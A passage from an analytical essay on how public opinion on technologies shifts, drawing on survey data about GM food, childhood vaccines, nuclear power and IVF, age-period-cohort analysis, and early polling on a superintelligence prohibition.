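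Rankings are less affected by the format. GM ingredients fell from fourth place in 2010 to eighth of 15 in 2019, according to an industry website's figures quoted by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food and disputes that Europeans have stopped caring about it. The later list included newer topics such as microplastics, but the drop suggests that GM food had become less prominent among people's worries. In 2025 it was still outside the top five.

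People also rarely mention GM food when they aren't given a list of concerns. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022) asked people to describe in their own words what worried them most about food. Only 3% mentioned genetic modification, though 14% did in Austria and 10% in Hungary.

These food-safety surveys can't continue the older series on GM food because they measure concern, while the older series measured whether people thought GM food should be encouraged. Someone can firmly oppose GM food but seldom worry about it, especially if the local supermarket doesn't sell any. Low concern could even result from successful opposition. The surveys are good evidence that few Europeans have GM food on their minds, but they don't show how people would react if it appeared in the shops. A government that mistook low concern for consent might face renewed opposition.

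### Gene-edited crops and the new EU law

The EU will soon provide a partial test. Newer methods, which EU law calls new genomic techniques, let breeders change a plant's own DNA at chosen points or add genes from plants it could cross with, as in the cisgenic apples. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants with deliberate changes to their own DNA fell under the existing GM rules.

Europeans seem to mind cisgenesis and genome editing less than older genetic modification, but the evidence is limited. In 2010, majorities in 24 EU countries, including Austria, supported cisgenic apples. In the 2019 food-safety survey, only 4% picked genome editing as a concern, the lowest of the 15 topics, but only 22% had heard of it. Ingredients Network reports that the share concerned was 9% by 2025. That is still low, and part of the rise may come from more people knowing what genome editing is.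 Like the figures for GM food, the 2019 and 2025 figures measure worry rather than support.

The EU has relaxed its rules anyway. According to the European Commission, Parliament and the member states adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules remain in place. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the regulation divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants like any others. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GM rules. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter Category 1,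 according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

Opponents are challenging the regulation in court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU courts published two cases in September 2026, one from the Slovak government and one from a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association. The loss of labelling is among the main objections. In ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), Austria's GM-free food industry complains that the new law drops labelling and traceability for Category 1 products. If the regulation survives, Europeans may start eating gene-edited food without labels and before most of them have a view on it, much as Americans did with GM food in the 1990s.

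## Falling support for vaccines after decades of use

Europeans have had little chance to get used to GM food, but Americans have vaccinated children against measles since 1963. In 2000 the United States declared the disease eliminated, meaning that it no longer spread continuously there. American support for childhood vaccination has still fallen a long way since then, so a technology can lose support after decades of working well.

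### Gallup's American series

| | 1991 | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very important that parents vaccinate their children | – | 94% | 84% | 84% | 69% | 72% |
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | – | 6% | 9% | 11% | 20% | – |
| Government should require all parents to vaccinate | 81% | – | – | 62% | 51% | – |

The figures up to 2024 come from Gallup, except for the 1991 poll, which another firm ran. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, But Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) gives the latest figure, from October 2026.

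The share calling vaccination important fell 10 points between 2001 and 2015, held level until December 2019 and fell another 15 points by July 2024. Both falls are well outside the margin of error for the difference between two Gallup polls, which is about 6 points at most. The 3-point rise since 2024 is well within that margin, although Gallup titled its report *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026).

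Support has also become less intense. In 2001, 64% of Americans called vaccination "extremely" important, and in 2024, 40% did. The share calling it "very" important hardly changed.

Net support for a government vaccination requirement fell from +67 in 1991 to +6 in 2024 in Gallup's polling, which asks whether the government should require vaccination or "stay out of" it. The level of support depends heavily on the wording. In *One Year In* (2026), Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a health charity, reported that 77% of Americans would require parents to vaccinate children who attend school. *Most Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, new poll shows* (Rodriguez, 2025) reported that the same pollsters had found 79% support a year earlier, with 90% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans in favor.

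### The division by party

The second fall looks very different from the first when broken down by party. This table shows the share of each group calling vaccination extremely or very important, from Gallup's 2019 report and its 2024 data:

| | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 93% | 82% | 79% | 54% |
| Independents | 91% | 83% | 82% | 65% |
| Democrats | 97% | 88% | 92% | 94% |

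Between 2001 and 2015, support for vaccines fell by about 10 points in every political group. After 2019 it fell 25 points among Republicans and 17 among independents, and held steady among Democrats. Given each group's share of the 2024 sample, Republicans and independents each account for roughly half of the national fall.

Most American independents lean towards one of the parties, however. When Gallup counted these leaners with their party, nearly all of the fall was on the Republican side. On that basis, the share of Republicans calling vaccination "extremely" important dropped from 52% in 2019 to 27% in 2026. (Walker describes these figures as "extremely" and "very" combined. That can't be right, because the combined figure for Republicans in 2019 was 79%.)

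Republicans and Democrats also diverged in their beliefs about vaccine safety. The share of Republicans who think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 13% in 2019 to 32% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 7% to 5%. The best-known false claim is that vaccines cause autism, and far more people are unsure about it than believe it. In 2024, 20% of Republicans believed it, 20% rejected it and 60% didn't know.

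Some of the gap may come from people changing party. Gallup polls a new sample each time, so its data can't show whether Republicans turned against vaccines or people with doubts about vaccines became Republicans. Party switching could widen the gap, but it couldn't lower the national figure by 15 points, so many people must have changed their minds.

A change of opinion within one party can end a national majority. If a party's supporters make up 45% of the public and support among them falls by 25 points, national support falls by about 11 points, which would turn a 55% majority into a 44% minority.

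### Whether the conflict over COVID-19 vaccines spread to older ones

The usual explanation for the fall in Republican support is spillover, meaning that Republicans' distrust of COVID-19 vaccines spread to vaccines they had previously accepted. COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, and by late 2021 many governments and employers required them. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to refuse the vaccines and to resent the requirements.

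The timing fits the pandemic as a cause. Gallup finished its 2019 poll weeks before the pandemic began, and the fall appeared in its next poll, in 2024. It also appeared among supporters of the party that had objected to the COVID-19 vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was a leading figure in the anti-vaccine movement before he became health secretary, can't have caused the fall from office, because he didn't take office until 2025.

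Pew Research Center polls suggest that opposition to requiring vaccines grew more than doubts about the vaccines themselves. Support for requiring the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in public schools fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2023, and from 79% to 57% among Republicans. Yet in both years, 88% of Americans thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. CMM's *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines* (2026) similarly reports that 84% of Americans, including 81% of Republicans, called vaccines for diseases such as measles safe for children in a February 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, little changed from 2020.

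This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that a third of Republicans think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases. Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap. Gallup asked about "vaccines" in general, which after 2020 could easily make people think of COVID-19 shots, while Pew and Reuters asked about measles specifically. If so, some of the apparent loss of faith in older vaccines is distrust of a newer one. A survey by the health research organisation KFF (2026) shows that parents do distinguish between vaccines. Nine in ten said it was important for children to have the MMR and polio vaccines, and fewer said the same of flu and COVID-19 shots.

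Harvard's polling gives no sign that the pandemic immediately damaged confidence in childhood vaccines across the public as a whole. The share of Americans calling these vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, when the argument over COVID-19 vaccines was still intense, and then fell to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. Confidence could still have fallen among Republicans by 2022 if it rose more among Democrats.

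The party gap had also started to widen earlier, from 4 points in 2001 to 6 in 2015 and 13 in 2019, although with only a few hundred people in each group the last increase could be noise. Spillover probably explains much of the Republican fall, mainly because no other explanation fits both the timing and the party pattern as well. A panel survey running since 2019 would be a much better test.

Party loyalties have since quickly changed how much people say they trust the health authorities. Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation found that trust in recommendations from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell from 77% to 50% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the first year under Kennedy. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%. Democrats' support for vaccines did not collapse along with their trust in the CDC.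 If public support for superintelligence rested on trust in the regulator that had declared it safe, a change of government could remove that support within a year.

### The British MMR scare

Britain had its own vaccine scare two decades earlier, and vaccination rates there largely recovered. In February 1998 the medical journal The Lancet published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. The paper raised the possibility of a link between these conditions and the MMR vaccine. At a press conference about the paper, Wakefield recommended giving children three separate vaccines instead of the combined one until researchers had settled the matter.

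Official statistics for England show what happened to the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday:

| | MMR coverage at age two |
|---|---|
| 1995–96, before the scare | 92% |
| 2003–04, the lowest point | 80% |
| 2013–14, after recovery | 93% |
| 2023–24 | 89% |

MMR coverage fell gradually over several years after the paper appeared, most steeply around 2001 and 2002, when newspapers gave the story the most attention. Opinion and vaccination began to recover at about the same time. In the health department's regular surveys, the share of mothers who thought MMR was riskier than the diseases it prevents fell from 24% in 2002 to 14% in 2006.

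The loss was reversible partly because it rested on a specific claim that researchers could test. A 2002 Danish study of more than 500,000 children found no higher rate of autism among those who had received MMR. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had paid Wakefield, and most of his co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation. Coverage had already been rising for about six years when The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010.

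Politics also helped, because the government defended the combined vaccine throughout and rejecting MMR never became a lasting mark of party loyalty, although some Conservatives called for the health service to offer separate vaccines. American doubts are harder to reverse because they extend to vaccines in general, so no single finding could dispel them, and because many of the people who hold them belong to the party now in power.

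Even in Britain, coverage took ten years to recover from its lowest point. In the meantime, children who had missed the vaccine as toddlers remained vulnerable, and many of them were among the roughly 1,200 suspected measles cases in the Swansea-area outbreak of 2012 and 2013. Coverage has since fallen again without a scare on the scale of 1998, losing about a third of its gains by 2023–24.

### Whether success weakens support

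Doctors often say that vaccines lose support because they work so well. Before the measles vaccine was introduced in 1963, the disease infected several million Americans a year and killed hundreds, so most parents had seen it. Once vaccination had made measles rare, parents still saw the sore arms and fevers that vaccines cause, and read about supposed injuries, but they rarely saw the illness that vaccines prevented.

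A simple calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose $p$ is the chance that an unvaccinated child will catch a disease, $d$ is the harm the disease would do, and $v$ is the harm a parent expects from the vaccine. A parent thinking only of their own child has reason to vaccinate if

$$p \times d > v.$$

When nearly everyone else vaccinates, $p$ becomes very small, so even a slight fear of the vaccine can outweigh its benefit. By the same argument, support should recover when the disease returns and $p$ rises.

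American polls only partly fit the idea that people value vaccines less as the diseases they prevent become rare. Measles was already rare in 2001, when 94% of Americans called vaccination important, and adults under 30 valued it about as highly as those over 65. Measles had become more visible by the time support fell. Gallup's 2015 poll came weeks after an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California, and its 2019 poll came at the end of a year with more measles cases than any since 1992. In both polls, support was 10 points lower than in 2001.

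The success of vaccines in making measles rare doesn't explain the party gap either. Democrats and Republicans had about equally little experience of the disease, but after 2019 only Republicans lost much confidence in vaccination.

Greater attention to the disadvantages of vaccines could explain the first fall in support. Gallup found that the share of Americans who had heard at least a fair amount about possible disadvantages rose from 39% in 2001 to 73% in 2015. But by 2024, after the larger drop in support, that share was down to 63%, so hearing more criticism is a poor explanation for the second fall.

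The rarity of measles probably made support for the vaccine easier to lose, without determining when or among whom it would fall. People who remember a disease have a reason to ignore a rumour or a party leader who plays down the vaccine, while people who have never seen it have to rely on what others tell them.

A prohibition on superintelligence could face the same problem. If it prevented a disaster, nobody would see the disaster, but people might complain constantly about the medical and economic benefits they believed they were missing. A majority for lifting the ban could then grow because the ban had worked, even if the danger had not passed.

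### Opinion and vaccination rates

Vaccination rates have fallen much less than support for vaccines. According to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026), the share of American children starting kindergarten with their MMR doses fell 2.8 points, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. The share of adults calling vaccination extremely or very important fell 15 points between 2019 and 2024.

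People can think vaccination only "somewhat" important and still vaccinate their children, so the share of Americans who call it "not very" or "not at all" important is a better guide to behaviour. That share doubled from 6% in 2019 to 12% in 2024, while the share of kindergartners without full MMR protection rose from 4.8% to 7.6%.

Parents' own accounts roughly match this. In a survey of more than 2,700 parents by KFF (2025) and the Washington Post, one in six had delayed or skipped at least some standard vaccines, according to a report on Black Belt News Network. About 9% had skipped the polio or MMR vaccine.

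School rules also keep vaccination rates up when enthusiasm drops. Every state requires several vaccines for school but allows medical exemptions, and most also allow religious or other non-medical ones. Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026) reports that the share of kindergartners with an exemption reached a record 4.2% in 2025–26, up from 3.6% a year earlier. Medical exemptions have stayed at about 0.2% for a decade, so non-medical ones account for the increase. The exemption rate was 17.5% in Idaho and under 0.5% in Connecticut.

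Connecticut is one of five states that allow only medical exemptions. According to KTVZ, four of them were among the ten states that reached 95% MMR coverage in 2024–25, and there were no figures for the fifth. Strict laws may survive mainly in states where people already favour vaccination, so this comparison can't show how much the laws raise coverage. Mississippi is a better test, because a federal court ruling led to religious exemptions there in 2023. Exemptions jumped at once, and MMR coverage has since dropped by about a point. England had no school requirement to slow the decline after 1998, which may be one reason its coverage fell by 12 points.

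Small declines matter a great deal for measles. In a population with no immunity, each infected person passes it on to about 12 to 18 others. If that number is $R_0$, the share of people who must be immune to stop sustained spread is

$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0},$$

or roughly 92% to 94%. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of people, so coverage has to reach about 95% or slightly more. The United States was therefore close to the threshold in 2019–20. Unvaccinated children also tend to live near one another, which allows outbreaks even where the national average looks adequate.

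Vaccination depends on nearly everyone taking part, so it can start to fail while more than two-thirds of the public still strongly supports it. For most other technologies, a fall in support from 84% to 69% would leave a majority in favor and have little practical effect.

### American policy and measles in 2025–2026

Federal policy has moved in the same direction as Republican opinion. At the start of 2026, the Trump administration cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports that a federal judge in Boston temporarily blocked the changes in March. In August, Donald Trump called for new recommendations that would spread childhood shots over separate visits. KFF (2026) describes an executive order that includes splitting the MMR vaccine into three, much as Wakefield proposed in 1998.

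Harvard's 2026 poll found that 58% opposed reducing the recommended vaccine schedule and 42% supported it. KFF's autumn survey found that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, even though confidence in many long-standing vaccines remained high in both parties. Many people seem to accept vaccines but doubt the recommended schedule. Drew Altman, KFF's chief executive, similarly argues in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* (2026) that firm opponents are few and that many more people are in a "muddled middle".

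Measles has meanwhile returned to the United States, which had fewer than 300 cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at 5,412 by mid-November, with 10 deaths. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status because the same strain had circulated for at least 12 months. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day, and Canada had lost its status a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The new federal policies can't explain most of the gap in protection, because children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due their first MMR dose around 2021.

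If support for vaccines falls because people no longer see a disease, that support should now be recovering. Gallup's October poll, taken during the worst year for measles since 1991, found at most a small improvement. YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) reports that in late November few Americans were worried about measles affecting their own families. Parents may respond before the wider public does, but national figures will be slow to show it because babies born in 2026 won't appear in the kindergarten statistics until about 2031.

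## Change between generations

Every year fewer Americans are old enough to remember measles as a common childhood disease, and fewer Europeans remember Chernobyl. If people form their views of a technology when they are young and then keep them, national opinion will slowly shift as older people die. Pollsters could then predict the shift by comparing age groups, but an age gap in a poll doesn't show that the young will keep their views as they age.

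### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

Suppose yearly polls on some technology find that support is half a point lower for each extra year of age, and that it rises by half a point a year in every age group. Perhaps people become less favourable as they grow older, while events gradually make everyone more favourable, so that the two effects cancel out in each person. Or perhaps nobody ever changes, but people born in each year are half a point more favourable than those born the year before. The polls would be identical in both cases, because age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth:

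$$-0.5 \times \text{age} + 0.5 \times \text{year} = 0.5 \times \text{year of birth}.$$

If events stopped helping the technology, support would level off under the age-and-period explanation but keep rising for decades under the cohort explanation.

More interviews would not settle the matter. Let $a$, $p$ and $c$ be the yearly effects of age, period and cohort. For any number $v$,

$$a \cdot \text{age} + p \cdot \text{year} + c \cdot \text{birth} = (a+v) \cdot \text{age} + (p-v) \cdot \text{year} + (c+v) \cdot \text{birth},$$

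so there are infinitely many combinations that fit the data equally well. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, describes them as lying on a "line of solutions". The data do fix the sums $a+p$ and $p+c$. The sum $a+p$ is how much a person changes from one year to the next, which is what a panel survey measures. Even a perfect panel therefore can't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of the times.

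To go further, researchers have to make an assumption, and their choice can greatly change the result. They can fix one of the three trends, for instance by assuming that ageing has no effect of its own. In a study of mental health that Bell describes, assuming no period trend turned an apparent dip and recovery in midlife into a steady decline with age. Fosse and Winship showed in 2019 that weaker assumptions, such as one about the direction of an effect, can narrow the range of possible answers considerably. Researchers can also replace year of birth with whatever they think makes cohorts differ, such as years of schooling, but this works only if they have measured everything that matters. Bell warns against methods that hide the assumption. For example, sorting people into five-year birth groups lets the software produce an answer, but a different grouping can produce a very different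 one.

The problem affects only steady trends. Researchers can detect a generation that differs from those before and after it, and Bell cites a study that found a lasting effect on mortality among people born around the flu pandemic of 1919. Researchers could also detect a "Chernobyl generation" if people who were young in 1986 remained more hostile to nuclear power than people born before or after them.

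*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) treats a cohort effect as the result of events that affect some ages differently from others, rather than treating age, period and cohort as three independent forces. This is a natural way to think about accidents, since a Chernobyl generation could exist only if the accident affected young people differently from older people.

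### Evidence that adults rarely change their minds for good

The theory that opinion changes through cohort replacement depends on people's views settling early. In one version, the "impressionable years" hypothesis, views change easily in early adulthood and then harden quickly. In another, they harden gradually throughout life.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether adults' views are settled. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds and stick to the new view, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they only wander from a fixed view and return to it, both earlier answers should predict the third equally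 well. The model is

$$\text{expected third answer} = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi \times \text{second} + (1-\varphi) \times \text{first}],$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent people are. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means no lasting change, and values closer to 1 mean more of it.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

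Of the 183 questions, 108 (59%) showed some evidence of lasting change and 75 showed none. Lasting change involved less than 1% of people over two years on most questions, and no more than 5% on any. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, national opinion would move by only 5 points in a decade.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, found even less change. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each of three panels, which gave them 536 sets of answers. (The abstract calls these "more than 500 questions".) A model of settled views fitted better for 71% of the sets, a model of lasting change fitted better for 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions pointed to lasting change in every panel, and they were about behaviour (reading a newspaper, owning a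 gun and going to a bar) rather than opinion.

Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people, but the pattern was weak. Of the 108 questions with any lasting change in the 2020 study, 14 showed more of it among younger people and 8 among older people. The other 86 showed no consistent difference. On a few subjects, including whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative, evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

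People were also more likely to change their minds about high-profile issues. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed this kind of change, at a time when Americans were arguing about same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also grew over the same period, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that growth mainly to younger generations replacing older ones rather than to people changing their minds.

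The 2020 model ignores any shift that moves everybody's answers equally in one direction, as a disaster might. The 2021 study partly makes up for this, because a model with no change in the average answer fitted 83% of the sets acceptably. But four years without major events on most subjects can't show how people's answers would change after a reactor explosion.

### Whether views on new technologies are settled

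Most of the questions were about subjects that adults had known all their lives, such as race, religion and the role of government, whereas a new technology is unfamiliar at first. Within two weeks of Louise Brown's birth in 1978, older Americans were much less favourable to IVF than younger ones. No one over 50 could have formed a view of successful IVF treatment while growing up, so people must have judged it by something they already had, perhaps their religious beliefs or their education. So someone can have settled values and still be forming an opinion of a particular technology.

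In these studies too, a person whose view counts as "settled" may not hold a firm opinion, because someone with no opinion who answers at random also shows no lasting change. On an unfamiliar technology, many adults may form their first real view in middle age. The share of Australians with no opinion on donating spare embryos fell from 25% to 5% in 11 years. Most of that drop must have come from adults making up their minds, because only about a fifth of the adult population is replaced in that time.

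Opinion can also change because the subject of the question has changed. Of all the questions, the one about confidence in the people running the US executive branch showed the most lasting change, mainly when a new president took office between interviews. Poll questions about AI have the same problem, because the systems people have in mind change every year.

American support for nuclear energy seems to vary somewhat around a fixed level. In Gallup's polls it has ranged from 44% to 62% since 1994 and is now 4 points above where it began. But the Dutch panel was more hostile to nuclear energy 19 months after Chernobyl than before it, and Republican support for vaccines fell sharply after 2019. These cases suggest that a big enough event or party dispute can change adults' minds for years.

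### How fast replacement could change support

Gallup's poll of August 1978 gives enough detail to work out how quickly replacement might have raised support for IVF. The Ethics Advisory Board reprinted these results by age:

| | Favour | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 50 and over | 47% | 36% | 17% |

Harris found the same pattern among women. Approval was 40% among those aged 50 and over, 54% among those aged 30 to 49 and more than 60% among those under 30.

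A person who turns 18 and dies at 78 is an adult for 60 years, so in a stable population about one adult in 60, or 1.7%, dies each year and a new adult takes their place. Suppose that the people who die have the same views as the over-50s and that new adults have the same views as the under-30s. Support then rises each year by

$$0.017 \times (71 - 47) \approx 0.4 \text{ points},$$

or about 4 points a decade. The true figure could be higher, because most people who die are well over 50 and may have been less favourable than the average 50-year-old.

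The rate also depends on what later generations think. If all new adults had stayed at 71%, the older groups would have come to match them as they aged, and the rise in national support would have slowed and stopped at 71%. If the gap had persisted, which requires each generation to be more favourable than the last, replacement would have raised support from 60% in 1978 to about 79% in 2024. That is close to the 82% of Americans who told Gallup in 2024 that IVF was morally acceptable, although Gallup's question was different.

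The 1978 figures come from a single year, so they can't show whether young people kept their views. Some of the gap probably reflected stage of life. Harris found 66% approval among women who planned to have children, compared with 52% among all women, and people in their twenties have more reason to imagine needing IVF. If that were the whole explanation, the young would have become less favourable as they aged, and generational replacement wouldn't have changed overall opinion. But older Americans had also generally spent less time at school, and people with less schooling were much less favourable. Any part of the gap due to education would probably have lasted, because adults keep their education as they age.

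Younger people are sometimes less keen on new uses of IVF. In Australian surveys from 2007 and 2016, they were more likely than older people to strongly disapprove of using it to choose a baby's sex.

Australian approval of IVF for infertile couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, or 0.45 points a year, a pace that generational replacement could nearly match. From the low of 1982, the rise was about 0.9 points a year, more than twice the American estimate, so at least the rebound from that low probably came from people changing their minds. *The Australian Community Does Not Support Gender Selection by IVF* (Kovacs, McCrann and colleagues, 2013) later reported 91% support in a telephone survey of 650 people. This suggests that the slow rise continued, although the earlier interviews were face to face. The published Australian series has no breakdown by age, so the part played by replacement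 is unknown.

Public opinion changes much faster after accidents than through generational replacement. After Three Mile Island, the equivalent of 12 or 13 people in 100 switched sides within weeks. At 0.4 points a year, replacement would take about 30 years to produce the same change. According to *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026), Atsuko Kitada found that clear opposition to nuclear power in Japan rose from between 20% and 30% before Fukushima to 70% within months. Replacement would take at least a century to produce that increase.

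There is also a limit on what replacement can do, whatever the age gap. If 5% of adults have been replaced, support can't have changed by more than 5 points for that reason, even if everyone who died was a supporter and everyone who came of age was an opponent. Applying the same 1.7% rate to changes in several countries gives a rough test:

| | Change in support | Years | Most that replacement could explain |
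|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting reactors, Japan, 2022–2023 | +13 points | 1 | 2 points |
| GM food, Netherlands, 2002–2005 (acceptance ratio) | −25 points | 3 | 5 points |
| Importance of childhood vaccination, US, 2019–2024 | −15 points | 4.6 | 8 points |
| Using nuclear energy, US, 2016–2025 | +17 points | 9 | 15 points |
| IVF for married couples, Australia, 1981–2001 | +9 points | 20 | 34 points |

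Real age gaps are far smaller than the 100 points assumed in calculating this limit. If the age gap on nuclear energy had been as large as the one on IVF, generational replacement would have contributed less than 4 of the 17 points that support for nuclear energy gained in the United States. Replacement could plausibly account for most of the change only in the Australian case.

Generational replacement matters more the longer a prohibition lasts. After 20 years, about a third of adults would have been too young to take part in the original decision. A majority could hold throughout that time even as many of its members were replaced.

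### Looking for a Chernobyl generation

Memories of nuclear accidents can't be decisive for most Americans' views on nuclear power. In 1994, when nearly every adult had lived through both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 57% told Gallup that they favoured using nuclear energy. People often attribute older people's distrust of nuclear power to these memories, and the lack of them is a reasonable guess about why some young people are open to it. In the Los Angeles Times' *A new generation finds promise in nuclear energy* (2024), the anti-nuclear campaigner David Weisman says that young Americans "don't remember how paralyzed with fright the nation was" after Three Mile Island.

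*Yes to nuclear power?*, a Danish study by Hedegaard and Kongshøj, comes closest to a proper test. It compared election surveys from 1979 and 1981 with a survey from 2022 and found indications of a cohort effect linked to people's formative years. Because the surveys span four decades, the study could compare people born at the same time when they were about 20 and when they were over 60. The gap between 1981 and 2022 is a weakness, since people's views could have changed and changed back without the surveys showing it. It is also hard to attribute a cohort effect in Denmark to Chernobyl alone, because the country's long political fight over nuclear power ended in 1985, the year before the accident, and the same people were young during both.

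In Japan, the age gap in opinion on nuclear power seems to come from the Fukushima accident. Kitada (2024) analysed existing polls and found that young people were more positive than older people after the accident, because it had changed opinion differently in different age groups. Kitada then surveyed people in their 20s and 60s online, and found that the younger group was less aware of the risks and knew fewer negative facts. Most of the younger group were schoolchildren in 2011, so living through the disaster as children doesn't seem to have made them especially hostile to nuclear power. But if they are more positive mainly because they know less about the risks, they may become less positive as they learn more.

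A poll by the Russian firm Levada found that 30% of Russians thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, down from 69% in 2000 (The Moscow Times, 2019). A Levada sociologist explained that "the generation that remembers the accident is disappearing", but that can't be the whole explanation. At 1.7% a year, about 32% of adults would have been replaced in 19 years. That is less than the 39-point fall, even if everyone who died had expected another accident and no new adult did. Many Russians who remembered Chernobyl must have stopped expecting another. The question was about the likelihood of an accident, so it doesn't show how many people supported nuclear power.

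Forty years after Chernobyl, SINUS-Institut and YouGov asked Germans whether the accident had changed their basic attitude to nuclear power. Of those who had heard of it, 53% said it had not. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes people too young in 1986 to have had an attitude to change, and because the Dutch panel showed that people are poor judges of how much an accident changed their views.

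Having no memory of Chernobyl doesn't guarantee growing support either. In Sweden, Analysgruppen (2026) found that 45% of people aged 18 to 29, all born at least nine years after Chernobyl, would build new reactors if necessary, down from 54% in autumn 2022. Another 42% would use the existing reactors without building more, and only 4% wanted politicians to phase nuclear power out. Some of the fall may be sampling error, but a 2022 forecast of rising support among young adults would so far have been too optimistic.

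The Danish evidence suggests that formative years matter, and the Japanese evidence suggests that an accident can affect age groups differently. But none of these results establishes that people who were young in 1986 are still more hostile to nuclear power than people born earlier or later.

### GM food and vaccines

Support for GM food fell too fast in several countries for generational replacement to be the main cause. In the Netherlands and Spain, it fell by more in three to five years than replacement could explain, so many adults must have turned against GM food. National totals can't show whether the young turned first, or whether people who came of age during the controversy of the late 1990s have stayed more hostile than others. Answering these questions would require tracking each birth cohort through all the Eurobarometer surveys.

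The evidence on vaccine opinion by age comes only from 2001, when the youngest and oldest adults in Gallup's poll valued vaccination about equally. Replacing the oldest adults with the youngest would therefore not have changed national support. For support to fall 10 points by 2015, either people changed their minds or those who became adults after 2001 valued vaccination much less than that year's young adults had. Support among Republicans later fell too fast for generational replacement to explain most of the drop.

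## Public opinion on AI and superintelligence so far

Pollsters have tracked opinion on the four older technologies for decades, but regular polls on AI began only in 2021, and almost all of them are about AI in general. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people who answer questions about it are largely reacting to the pollster's description.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll

FLI bases its claim that superintelligence lacks public buy-in on a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers online interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", close to the definition in FLI's statement. It also asked about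 "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The well-known 64% figure combines the first two answers about superhuman AI. Mowshowitz read it as agreement with the statement, but only 34% chose an answer that resembles the statement. The other 30% want superhuman AI never to be developed, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes. The article discloses that FLI gives money to its publisher. Neither answer mentioned public buy-in, so the poll doesn't show how many Americans think a prohibition should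 last until the public approves.

The 5% figure for the status quo needs a similar correction, because the Future of Life Institute counts only people who want development "as quickly as possible". Another 11% chose normal business processes, which many people would also call the status quo. Hardin reports Max Tegmark saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes the 11%, the ambiguous group and people who gave no clear answer.

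The 30% who answered "never" are a larger share than in the earlier cases. In 1978 only 5% of the women Harris polled thought IVF should never be available, and after Three Mile Island 15% to 20% of Americans wanted to close every nuclear plant permanently. If everyone who asked for proof of safety accepted it, support for superhuman AI would reach 50% of adults (16% plus 34%). A clear majority would also require support from much of the ambiguous group, or from people who now say "never".

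### What the sponsor and the wording may have contributed

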